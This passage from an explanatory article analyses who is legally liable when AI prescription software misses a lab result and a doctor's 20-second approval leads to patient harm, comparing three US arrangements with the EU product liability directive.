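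Under the directive, patients must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. They must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Breaking mandatory safety rules can also create a presumption of defect, and those rules will probably include the AI Act's oversight requirements once they apply to medical devices.

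Makers can remain liable for faults that appear after sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused them. They also can't limit by contract what they owe an injured person, so a cap like Doctronic's would not work against such a claim.

The directive does not cover a doctor's negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

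### Twenty seconds to approve a prescription

Suppose software recommends renewing a patient's prescription for spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people with failing kidneys. A blood test two weeks earlier showed that the patient's kidneys were failing, but the software did not take it into account. A doctor approves the renewal in 20 seconds. The patient then has a cardiac arrest and survives with brain damage.

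In the first arrangement, the doctor works for a hospital and could have found the test in the patient's record. The patient would probably claim against both the doctor and the hospital. The computer log, which the hospital might have kept to prove human oversight, shows that the doctor never opened the record. The doctor can reply that the hospital expected 180 approvals an hour, which strengthens the case against the hospital but may not excuse the doctor. The software's maker will argue that the doctor was supposed to check. *Lowe* suggests that this defence could fail if, for example, the screen implied that the software had already reviewed the test results.

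In the second arrangement, the maker sold the software as autonomous and accepted liability, and the clinic added the 20-second check as a precaution. If the clinic followed the instructions and the software failed, the maker should pay. But the maker might argue that the check made the product advisory and that the doctor made the decision. Unless the contract rules out this argument, the clinic would be legally safer without the check.

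In the third arrangement, the doctor reviews renewals for a company like Doctronic and sees only the patient's answers and the dispensing record. Spending twenty minutes on the review would not have revealed the blood test, although a careful doctor might have refused to renew the drug without one. The patient can claim against the doctor and the company, subject to the company's terms. The state's promise on professional conduct covers doctors who serve only as the named prescriber, so it would probably protect a doctor who had not looked at the case at all but may not protect this one, who reviewed it badly.

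If the same thing happened in the EU with software covered by the new directive, the maker of a defective product would have to pay the patient in full despite the doctor's hurried approval. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. But the patient would still have to prove that the software was defective, and the maker could reply that it worked as designed and that the hospital had failed to connect it to the laboratory results.
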